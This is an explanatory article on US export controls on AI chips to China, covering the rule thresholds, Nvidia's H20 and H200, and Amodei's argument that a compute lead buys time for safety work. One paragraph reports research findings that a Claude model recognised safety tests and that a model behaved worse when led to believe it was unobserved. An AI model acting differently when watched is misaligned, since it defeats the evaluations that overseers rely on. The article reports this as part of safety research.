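# Safety rationales for AI chip export controls against China and their 2025 reversals

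## What do the chip controls restrict, and how do they work?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most capable chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the equipment that makes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first rules that month and tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024. Officials gave mostly military reasons. Some people worried about AI accidents and loss of human control backed the rules because they thought a lead in computing power might give American developers time to be careful. In 2025 the Trump administration partly reversed the policy. It withdrew a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, and let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to fit the earlier limits, and later the much stronger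 H200. How much those decisions helped China depends on what the limits measured, and they measured some things better than others.

### Why AI runs on special chips

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and running it mostly means multiplying grids of numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary computer's central processor does a few of these calculations at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first developed for video games, has thousands of small cores that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the American company that dominates the GPU market, adapted its chips to AI. In 2016 Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of 32-bit ones and can be processed faster. A year later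 it added Tensor Cores, which multiply whole grids of numbers; the first version did 64 multiply-and-add steps in one tick of the chip's clock.

Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, the chips process an enormous amount of text or other data and adjust the model's weights as they go. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. Inference is running a finished model to answer a request. One answer takes very little arithmetic compared with a training run, but a popular service produces millions of answers a day, and the speed of much of that work is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can travel between processor and memory. The best AI chips get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks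 of memory chips that sit right beside the processor.

Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. American and South Korean companies lead in memory. AMD and Intel sell competing GPUs, and by 2025 AMD's best slightly outperformed Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge the margin too small to affect the market, partly because so much AI software depends on Nvidia's programming tools. In China, Huawei designs the main domestic alternative, the Ascend series.

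### How a licence works

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a classification number and a technical description. Advanced AI chips have had their own entry, 3A090, since October 2022. An exporter must apply for a licence before shipping a chip that meets the entry's description to a destination the control covers. A chip that falls short of the description needs no licence under that entry, however useful it may be for AI.

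BIS judges each licence application under the review policy it has published for the destination. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a problem. Under a presumption of denial, which applies to most AI chip applications for China, they refuse it unless the applicant shows good cause. Licence exceptions let a seller ship without a licence if it meets stated conditions, such as notifying BIS beforehand.

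Most of the chips are made in Asia, so the controls would achieve little if they covered only exports from the United States. BIS therefore relies on foreign direct product rules, which extend US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools when the goods are bound for particular countries or companies. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai can need a US licence even if it has never been in the United States.

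### October 2022: two limits, and the H800

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it was handling, also had to be at least 4,800. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, because a chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800.

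The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, goods for Chinese supercomputers and the help Americans could give advanced chip factories in China. BIS exempted chipmaking items from the presumption of denial if they were going to plants in China owned by companies from the United States or certain friendly countries. It would consider those items case by case.

Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, just met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Its successor, the H100, far exceeded them. But the controls applied only to chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid them by going below one, and it released the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, these used basically the same silicon as the A100 and H100, with slower links between chips and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulation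 needs but AI mostly does not. The H800's processing power was still more than three times the limit.

Slow links between chips hinder training, but skilled programmers can limit the effect by having chips exchange less data or exchange it while they compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did this on a few thousand H800s. The 2022 rule had therefore left China able to buy a chip nearly as good for AI as the best on the market.

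### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the entry because it had learned that chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as chips above them. The new text of 3A090 contains no test of chip-to-chip bandwidth, although the bureau says in a reply to public comments in the same document that it kept the test. A chip with enough processing power now needed a licence regardless of the speed of its links, which ended sales of the A800 and H800.

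BIS named its measure of processing power total processing performance, or TPP, and defined it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so in practice one takes the speed on the datasheet and multiplies it by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

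The second new measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each under the TPP limit, to match a restricted one. The strictest tier covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The second tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Sellers could ship second-tier data-centre chips to China under a licence exception if they notified BIS first and it did not object within 25 days. The entry did not cover chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres if their TPP was below 4,800, and those with a higher TPP could use the same exception.

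For a data-centre chip made in one piece, these rules in effect set a TPP ceiling of 2,400. A chip just above that figure avoids both tiers only if its density is under 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of advanced logic. That is nearly twice the area of Nvidia's largest single pieces of silicon at the time, which were already close to the limit of what chipmaking machines can print. A chip just under 2,400 only has to stay below a density of 3.2, for which 750 square millimetres is enough.

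### The H20, and what TPP leaves out

Nvidia built chips almost exactly to that limit. On 9 November 2023, eight days before the rule took effect, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that the company already had samples of three new chips for China, the strongest of which was the H20.

The table gives the calculation for the four chips that matter most in the later history. Nvidia often quotes speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that works when half the numbers in a grid are zeros. Without it, the speeds fall by half, according to a footnote in an H100 datasheet from Nvidia (2024). BIS counts only the slower, "dense" speed. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for both the H100 and the H200, so the table uses 1,979 trillion, the dense figure in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The A100's numbers come from Nvidia's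 A100 datasheet, and the H20's speed and memory bandwidth come from retail listings in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*.

| Chip | Dense speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP (speed × 8) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 1.6 to 2.0 | 600 |
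| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 900 |

The H20's TPP is 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its performance density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 and far below the H100's 19.4, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). Nvidia met both limits by disabling much of an H100-type chip. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports 78 active groups of cores, based on a test result, compared with 132 in the fastest H100. The missing cores explain only part of the drop in performance, because each remaining group runs 8-bit AI arithmetic at about a quarter of the H100's rate. Nvidia restored the links between chips to the full 900 gigabytes per second because BIS no longer used link speed to decide which chips to restrict.

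The H20 is a poor chip for training. Matching the raw computing power of 10,000 H100s would take almost 67,000 H20s. Those H20s would draw nearly four times as much power, at a rated 400 watts each against up to 700 for an H100, and splitting one training job across so many more chips creates engineering problems. Training on H20s is possible, but much more expensive than training on H100s.

The H20 can be faster than the H100 at inference, however, because it loads data from memory more quickly. When a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, writes an answer for one user, the chip has to load all 70 gigabytes of weights to produce each new piece of a word. It does only about two operations with each weight. On an H20 the loading takes 17.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic about half a millisecond. On an H100 the arithmetic is almost instantaneous, but the loading takes 21 milliseconds.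 Patel and colleagues put the H20's advantage in language-model inference at over 20 percent, close to what one would expect from memory bandwidth alone.

This does not hold for every kind of inference. A company that serves many users at once can load the weights once and use them for everybody, so arithmetic speed starts to matter. By the same rough estimate, arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on an H20 and near 300 on an H100. The chip must also fetch the stored text of each conversation from memory, which shifts the comparison back towards the H20. Processing a long prompt also depends heavily on arithmetic speed, because the chip can process all the words together.

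The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but Nvidia advertises up to 1.9 times the inference speed on a 70-billion-weight model, all because of the H200's larger and faster memory. TPP does not reflect that difference, and Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the limits on AI chips do not account for memory size or bandwidth.

### December 2024: memory and machines

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under the same entry as the chips, but did not restrict the H20. An HBM stack needs a licence if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, HBM2e and later standards generally exceed this limit, while the older HBM2 generally does not.

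The control covers only HBM sold separately. If HBM is already packaged with a processor, the processor's TPP and density determine whether the package needs a licence. Nvidia could therefore keep shipping H20s with 96 gigabytes of HBM. The burden fell on Chinese designers such as Huawei, which need HBM for their own processors.

The rest of the package targeted chip factories. BIS added more types of chipmaking equipment to the control list and wrote new foreign direct product rules for machines made in other countries, including machines containing chips that nobody could have produced without American technology. An accompanying rule put more Chinese chip factories and toolmakers on the Entity List, a register of organisations that face extra licence requirements. BIS also clarified that a software key is controlled in the same way as the program or machine it unlocks, so a seller could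 not lawfully ship a locked product and send the key later.

### Diversion and remote access

A buyer in China who cannot get a licence has two main ways round the rules. One is diversion, which means moving controlled chips to a forbidden user or country after a lawful sale. For example, a trading company in a third country might order servers and send them on. Diversion is illegal but hard to detect. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security responded by extending the licence requirement to several dozen more countries through which chips might pass, mostly with a presumption of approval, so that officials would at least see the orders. It also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were to be delivered, and gave exporters a list of warning signs.

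Remote access means renting computing time on chips that stay in another country. A Chinese developer sends its data and programs over the internet to a data centre abroad and gets back a trained model. Export controls of this kind apply when goods cross a border or change hands, and rented chips do neither. The 2023 rule therefore applies when a Chinese company buys H100s for its own data centre overseas, but not when it rents them from a foreign owner who acquired them lawfully. BIS knew of the practice in 2023 and asked cloud companies to comment on possible requirements to identify their customers, but the chip rules up to December 2024 left ordinary renting lawful.

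## How is a compute lead supposed to buy time for safety?

The chip limits restrict China's compute, the processing power its developers have for training and running AI models. People who support the limits for safety reasons argue that if American developers have far more compute, they will probably stay far enough ahead to have time to stop and check their work.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, gave the clearest version of this argument in a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and its success had led some people to doubt the export controls. Schneider asked Amodei how he had come to support the controls after warning for years about AI races.

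### The case for a margin

Amodei first considered a case in which two countries are level at every stage of AI development. AI has so much economic and military value that it would be rational for each to keep going without very strong evidence of danger, which he thought nobody had yet produced. The same pressure affects legislation. Opponents of US AI safety bills had argued that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct".

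A law can bind all the companies within one country at once. If Congress requires safety tests, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all have to run them, and none loses ground to the others. No authority can bind both the United States and China in this way. Amodei wanted the two governments to try to cooperate but expected little from it, perhaps agreements that would make things 10 percent safer. He had heard that China didn't show much interest when American officials raised AI safety.

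So he wanted a margin. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said. The United States could perhaps spend six months making sure its own systems were safe and still be a year and a half ahead.

A country can gain a lead by going faster or by slowing its rival. Going faster partly defeats the purpose, because a company rushing to build a lead has less time to be careful. Export controls widen the gap by slowing the rival. Amodei thought the United States would also need to speed up somewhat, but less if the controls worked.

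Amodei said the plan "may be futile" and involved "real trade-offs". He also thought that a lead of more than two years was not feasible, so the two-year lead in his example is a best case. Even that would require American companies to stop China from stealing their strongest models for two years, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model. Amodei called protecting the weights "quite challenging". Anthropic was then at level 2 on its own security scale, which is ordinary for a technology firm, while protection against theft by governments starts at level 4. He hoped that American counterintelligence would help, and that AI models would become good enough at cybersecurity to help defend themselves.

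Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so its chief executive also has a commercial motive for wanting Chinese developers to be short of chips. That is a good reason to examine each part of the argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

### What has to be true

The argument needs five premises:

1. Frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached so far, needs compute that China cannot get elsewhere in the years that matter.
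2. Having less compute delays China's models by a meaningful amount of time.
3. The leader spends part of that time on safety.
4. Time spent in this way lowers the risk.
5. The controls do not raise the risk by more in other ways.

Despite export controls, China could get compute by making chips, smuggling them or renting time on them abroad. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (late January 2025), Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, some of which appeared to have been smuggled. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He told ChinaTalk that Chinese-made chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, far too late to matter in his view, because the critical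 period would come by 2030 at the latest. Renting worried him less in the short run, since a provider can cut off a customer immediately, while a country that owns the chips can keep training new models.

This premise therefore depends on when the dangerous systems arrive. If they don't arrive until the late 2030s, China may already have caught up in chips, which would end the lead before anyone needed it.

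The idea that a compute lead buys time rests on scaling laws, the observation that models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of over 95 percent between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. But a country can get a strong model without training one from scratch, by stealing the weights, downloading an openly released model, or training its own model on a better model's answers (distillation).

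Amodei pointed out that running a stolen model is fairly easy, but using it to develop the next one is much harder. He still considered two years of protection possible. Hendrycks and colleagues think that security good enough to stop a superpower is implausible. They argue that it could take years of extreme effort and would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. If they are right, China could have the leader's best model soon after the leader does, however large the compute lead, though it would still have fewer chips for running copies of it and training a successor.

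A compute lead gives developers room to be cautious, but it does not make them use it. In Amodei's account, the government has an important role because a lead over China removes the objection that safety laws would let China win, and those laws then bind every American company. Without such laws, the companies still have to worry about competing with each other. A developer that is two years ahead of DeepSeek may be only two months ahead of its nearest American competitor. Theorists have used formal models of races to study whether leaders slow down in such conditions.

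A developer with six extra months would presumably use them to test its model, study how it works inside and correct its training. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise that it was in a test during some of Anthropic's safety evaluations, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it believed it was not being evaluated. More months of the same tests would do little about a model that behaves well only in tests. Interpretability, the study of what a model is computing inside, might help more. When the extra months come also matters, because some faults may appear only in stronger models and can't be studied until those models exist.

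The leader's caution also does not make the follower's systems safe. If China reaches the same capability 18 months later and takes no precautions, the lead has only postponed the danger from its systems. Amodei hoped that safety methods would spread in the meantime, and said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's.

Finally, the controls might add risks, for example by making China more willing to cut corners on safety or to sabotage American projects. Any such effects would reduce the benefit of the time gained.

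Most of these premises can be partly true. If the lead is eight months and American companies spend one of those months on safety, the argument still works, but the benefit is much smaller than in Amodei's example.

### From a compute ratio to months

A simple formula gives an idea of how much time a compute lead is worth. Let R be the ratio of the leader's training compute to the follower's, and let g be the factor by which both sides' training compute grows each year. The follower can match the model that the leader trains today once its own compute has grown R-fold. In L years it grows by a factor of g^L, so g^L = R, which gives

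L = ln R / ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm. L is the lead time in years.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold each year and the leader has ten times as much as the follower. Then the lead is L = ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.7 years. A two-year lead requires a ratio of 16. Halving the ratio shortens the lead by ln 2 / ln 4 years, or six months, whatever the initial ratio.

In Amodei's example, the safety buffer, meaning the part of the lead that the leader could spend on being careful, is only six months. If chip sales doubled China's training compute, a two-year American lead would fall to 18 months. A government that insisted on finishing 18 months ahead would then have no time to spend on safety, while one content to finish a year ahead would still have six months. The effect of the sales on safety would therefore depend partly on how large a margin the leader wanted to keep.

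The table gives the lead time in months for other ratios and growth rates.

| Compute ratio R | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 17.2 |
| 16 | 30.3 | 24.0 | 20.7 |

Each additional year of lead multiplies the compute advantage required. If compute grows fourfold a year, a two-year lead requires 16 times the follower's compute, and a three-year lead requires 64 times. Faster growth also shortens the lead that a given advantage provides, because the follower reaches the leader's present position sooner.

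These numbers are illustrative and rest on strong assumptions, including that both sides' compute grows at the same rate, so that R stays constant. Controls that become more effective over time would increase R and lengthen the lead.

The formula also assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms and that these do not improve. If Chinese engineers learned to get twice as much out of each chip as American ones, that would have the same effect as halving R. Shared improvements also shorten the lead, since the follower then needs less compute to match last year's best model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei mentions a 2020 estimate by his team that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by about 1.68 a year. If both sides get that improvement at the same time, effective compute grows 6.7-fold a year instead of fourfold. A tenfold advantage then gives a lead of about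 14.5 months instead of 20, and halving the advantage shortens the lead by a little over four months. A leader that keeps its best methods secret stays ahead for longer.

Amodei guessed that in early 2025 the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. This rate is a different quantity from g in the example, and it includes the effect of better hardware as well as better algorithms.

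The assumption about R is the most likely to mislead. People often estimate R from the number of AI chips in each country, but no country puts all its chips into one training run. The chips are divided among companies, which need many of them for experiments and for serving customers. If the United States had ten times China's compute, split equally between five companies, and China gave all of its compute to one developer, the largest American training run would have only twice the compute of the Chinese one. The lead would then fall from 20 months to six.

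In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Barath Harithas argues that the key question is whether China can gather enough compute for at least one laboratory to keep up. When the largest American clusters had about 100,000 chips, Harithas thought China could match them and could possibly keep up as they grew several times larger. China could no longer keep up once a single model needed millions of chips, which Harithas expected to happen by 2030 if the trend continued. On this view, the controls would produce little lead at first and a large one later.

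### Other arguments for the same policy

Supporters of the controls often combine the buffer argument with a separate argument for limiting how many people have access to dangerous AI. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang make this second argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper says governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It focuses mainly on terrorist groups and small pariah states, which might use AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid.

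To that end, they propose requiring sellers to get a licence that names the recipient of each chip. Even buyers with a good record would have to report every resale or move, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. The chips could also estimate their location from signal delays and shut down if somebody moved them to an unauthorised country.

China is largely a possible partner in this plan. The United States worked with the Soviet Union and China to control weapons of mass destruction out of self-interest, and after the Soviet collapse it helped Russia secure its leftover weapons material. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that self-interest would also lead China to guard its chips. They oppose selling chips to anybody who can pay, adversaries included, but they also expect superpowers not to accept a large disadvantage in AI. Their argument mostly requires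 a gap between a few responsible states and everybody else, rather than the gap between the United States and China that the buffer argument requires.

A stricter version of the argument would say that China should not have the technology either, because every additional frontier developer is another chance for something to go wrong. Amodei gave some evidence for this in the ChinaTalk interview. Anthropic had tested whether models would produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find in textbooks or on Google, and DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other the company had tested, with no safeguards against producing it. He did not think models were truly dangerous in this way yet, but expected they might be within a year or two.

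Chips can also serve as leverage. Amodei expected the American lead to last two years at most, so he thought some international arrangement would eventually have to follow, and he wanted the United States to negotiate it from a position of strength. The controls give Washington leverage only if it is willing to relax them in return for something, such as inspections of Chinese data centres. This is in tension with the buffer argument, because any chips that China receives under the deal shorten the American lead. Selling chips without conditions also shortens the lead, and it gives up the leverage.

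Another rationale is that democracies should lead in AI. Amodei fears that an authoritarian government with the strongest AI could dominate other countries and become almost impossible to overthrow at home. He counts this among the main dangers of AI, but it is mostly a concern about political and military power. It gives no reason to slow down, and a government that mainly wants to win may well use its entire lead to build stronger systems.

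If the buffer argument failed, whether the other three also failed would depend on the reason. They would still hold if American companies got their lead but used none of it for safety, or spent six months on safety work that made no difference, because none of them relies on the leader using its time well. The United States could still bargain with its chips, democracies would still be ahead, and fewer developers would have dangerous systems.

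China would have little reason to make concessions for American chips if it found enough compute elsewhere or did nearly as well without it. Democracies would then have to stay ahead by making faster progress themselves. The argument for keeping chips from terrorists would weaken least, because a small group cannot build its own chip factories. But that argument supports tracking chips more than it supports refusing to sell them to large Chinese companies. If the controls made war or sabotage more likely, supporters of all these arguments would have to weigh that risk against the benefits they expected.

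### How Amodei's case changed

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published about a week before the interview, Amodei wrote that the purpose of the controls was to keep democratic nations at the forefront of AI. If China could get millions of chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have extremely powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, and China might pull ahead because of its large industrial base and its readiness to direct talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Since AI can help to build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He did not mention a safety buffer in the essay, but in the interview he wanted to use part of the lead to be careful.

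A year later Amodei made both cases in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In the part about seizing power, he compares selling chips to the Chinese Communist Party with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company made the casings. Near the end, he returns to the buffer. He argues that nobody can stop AI or slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back, and he sees room only for "a slight moderation". In his view, denying those countries chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years would give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully, and laws would restrain the race between their own companies. He adds that American policymakers have largely rejected both the controls and the regulation that Anthropic was asking for.

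Some people who worry about AI risk accepted export controls but disliked the reasoning around them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Amodei about the controls, but thought such adversarial framing was unlikely to lead to good outcomes and objected to what looked like a commitment to racing.

By June 2026 Amodei was relying on mandatory model testing, rather than a compute lead, for safety. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the earlier push for chip controls and transparency laws as a way to "preserve optionality" while the risks were still unclear. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. Under his proposal, independent experts would test the strongest models for their ability to assist cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research, and the government could block a model that failed.

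He discussed chip controls in a separate part of the essay, on leadership by democracies. A coalition of democracies would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and try to attract other countries by making membership increasingly appealing. This combines the argument for a democratic lead with a form of leverage. A lead over China might still make Congress more willing to accept strict testing, but he no longer presented the controls as a way to buy time for it.

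*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay in September 2026 arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. He had made a similar argument to Schneider, that American companies could take more time while the controls kept China from overtaking them. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he disclosed a training delay at Anthropic in the essay's second part, published on 30 November.

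But he did not want the United States to stop on its own. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that in early December he said he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he doubted such an agreement would last and preferred a set of measures, including chip export controls, to slow AI worldwide. The two-year lead was supposed to let the United States take some extra time without waiting for China to agree. His warning against delaying alone suggests that he did not think the country had much time to spare, though a pause could last much longer than six months.

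## Why did safety advocates support the 2022–2024 controls, and what reasons did officials give?

Amodei set out the buffer argument in February 2025, more than two years after the first chip rule. By then officials had explained the controls many times, in speeches, briefings and the long introductions to BIS's rules. They also wanted a lead over China, but mainly because they expected the Chinese military to use the chips. BIS did not give accidents or loss of control as reasons in any of the three main rules. In the last one it mentioned a related worry, that AI could help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction.

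### Sullivan's speech

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind the controls in a speech to a technology summit three weeks before the first rule (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough for technologies on which many others depend, such as advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

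Sullivan talked about economic growth, military modernisation and a competitor determined to overtake the United States. The United States and its allies had restricted technology sales to Russia earlier that year, and he said Russia was now using chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded from this that export controls could harm adversaries and gradually weaken them on the battlefield. He mentioned AI only briefly, as one of several computing technologies, and did not mention accidents or loss of control.

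Two weeks later, Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on Biden's National Security Council, went over the same strategy, according to a Brookings (2022) transcript. Three years later, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he put Sullivan's phrase in historical context. Western countries coordinated their Cold War export controls through a committee called CoCom, and they did not aim to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind. Chhabra said this idea became popular only after the Soviet collapse, when the United States no longer had a major rival planning to fight it. He thought China was now such a rival, so the United States had to reconsider.

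Sullivan's policy and Amodei's argument both support strict limits on chips, but they imply different uses for the lead. Amodei wanted to use part of it for safety. If the aim is to have the largest possible lead, six months of extra testing works against that aim and needs a separate justification, which Sullivan did not give.

### The dangers BIS named

In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions faster and more accurately, plan logistics, and run autonomous systems for electronic warfare. The bureau said China was also using it to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor and track its citizens with AI. To show how serious the military threat was, it cited a US intelligence assessment that China meant to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

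Most AI chips go to companies, so BIS also had to explain why it was restricting civilian sales. It pointed to military-civil fusion, a Chinese government strategy for removing the barriers that separate civilian research and business from the military and defence industry. BIS argued that the strategy made it hard to tell which goods would end up in weapons.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the same reasons in October 2023, but said much more about frontier AI. It was now worried about "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", meaning general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses. It thought they could help to design weapons, recognise targets, guide missiles and carry out cyberattacks. One member of the public had objected that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China. BIS conceded that this might be true of some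 weapons, but said the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers used to design them, needed advanced chips.

In the same document, BIS told a commenter that Sullivan's speech had previewed the controls. The commenter doubted that the United States could keep as large a lead as possible if it acted alone and alienated its allies.

In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was restricting high-bandwidth memory because advanced AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction. It also cited powerful cyberattacks, military and intelligence uses, and mass surveillance.

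The table shows which dangers Sullivan and BIS gave as reasons.

| Danger | Sullivan, September 2022 | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule | December 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger Chinese military | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China designing weapons of mass destruction | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surveillance or repression | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks using AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
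| Non-experts making weapons of mass destruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Accidents or loss of control | No | No | No | No |

A safety rationale for the controls aims to prevent accidents, loss of control or catastrophic misuse of AI, rather than to gain a military or commercial advantage. The rule's line about non-experts qualifies, because a terrorist who made a biological weapon with an AI model's help would threaten China as well as the United States. But that line is only half a sentence, and the rule is mostly about China's military and chip industry.

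BIS appears to have taken the wording from Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order says a powerful model could pose a serious risk by, for example, making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or escaping human control through deception. BIS used the first two examples in similar words but left out the third. It did not give loss of control as a reason for keeping chips from China, although the administration had recognised the danger by late 2023.

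The law may partly explain why the rules do not mention accidents. BIS writes its rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and in the December 2024 rule it quoted purposes listed in the act, including countering military programmes that threaten the United States, stopping the spread of weapons and protecting human rights abroad. An official worried about a Chinese laboratory losing control of a model would still have had good reason to write about weapons. The omission is therefore only weak evidence of what individual officials believed.

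### Where officials came closest to the safety arguments

Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for the rules, described two aims for the restrictions at a briefing on 6 November 2023. According to the edited remarks in WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, she said that experts from civil society, industry and government were working out which technologies to restrict in order to limit China's access to the "dangerous absolute capabilities" that future models might have, and to keep a relative advantage over China for military and national security purposes.

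An absolute capability, such as the ability to design a new pathogen, is dangerous however far ahead the United States is. Kendler's first purpose therefore resembles the argument for limiting how many people have dangerous AI. But she also said the policy's intent had "not changed at all" since 2022, and the uses she listed were advanced weapons, malicious cyber activity and other military and intelligence applications.

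BIS was also interested in an idea that appealed to safety researchers: chips that would work normally in small groups but could not be used to train a frontier model. In the 2023 rule, it asked the public how a manufacturer could build them. In its example, a set of up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely within the set but send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second outside it, far less than the links on an H20 allow. The chips in a set would identify one another with cryptographic signatures, using keys stored in tamperproof hardware. A customer could train small or medium-sized models on these chips but would struggle to combine hundreds of sets into one large training run. BIS suggested that it might exempt such chips from the controls.

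Such a cap could stop a reckless developer as well as a military one. Kendler gave weapons modelling as an example of what the government wanted to prevent.

### Were the published reasons the main ones?

Chhabra suggested in 2025 that the reasons officials gave publicly did not quite match their thinking. He told ChinaTalk that "a big focus" in 2022 had been the development of language models and where it was heading, but that people at the time could more easily understand that computers with these chips model nuclear explosions and design weapons. He said the chips were used for such work, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guessed that it took perhaps 2 percent of the chips at most.

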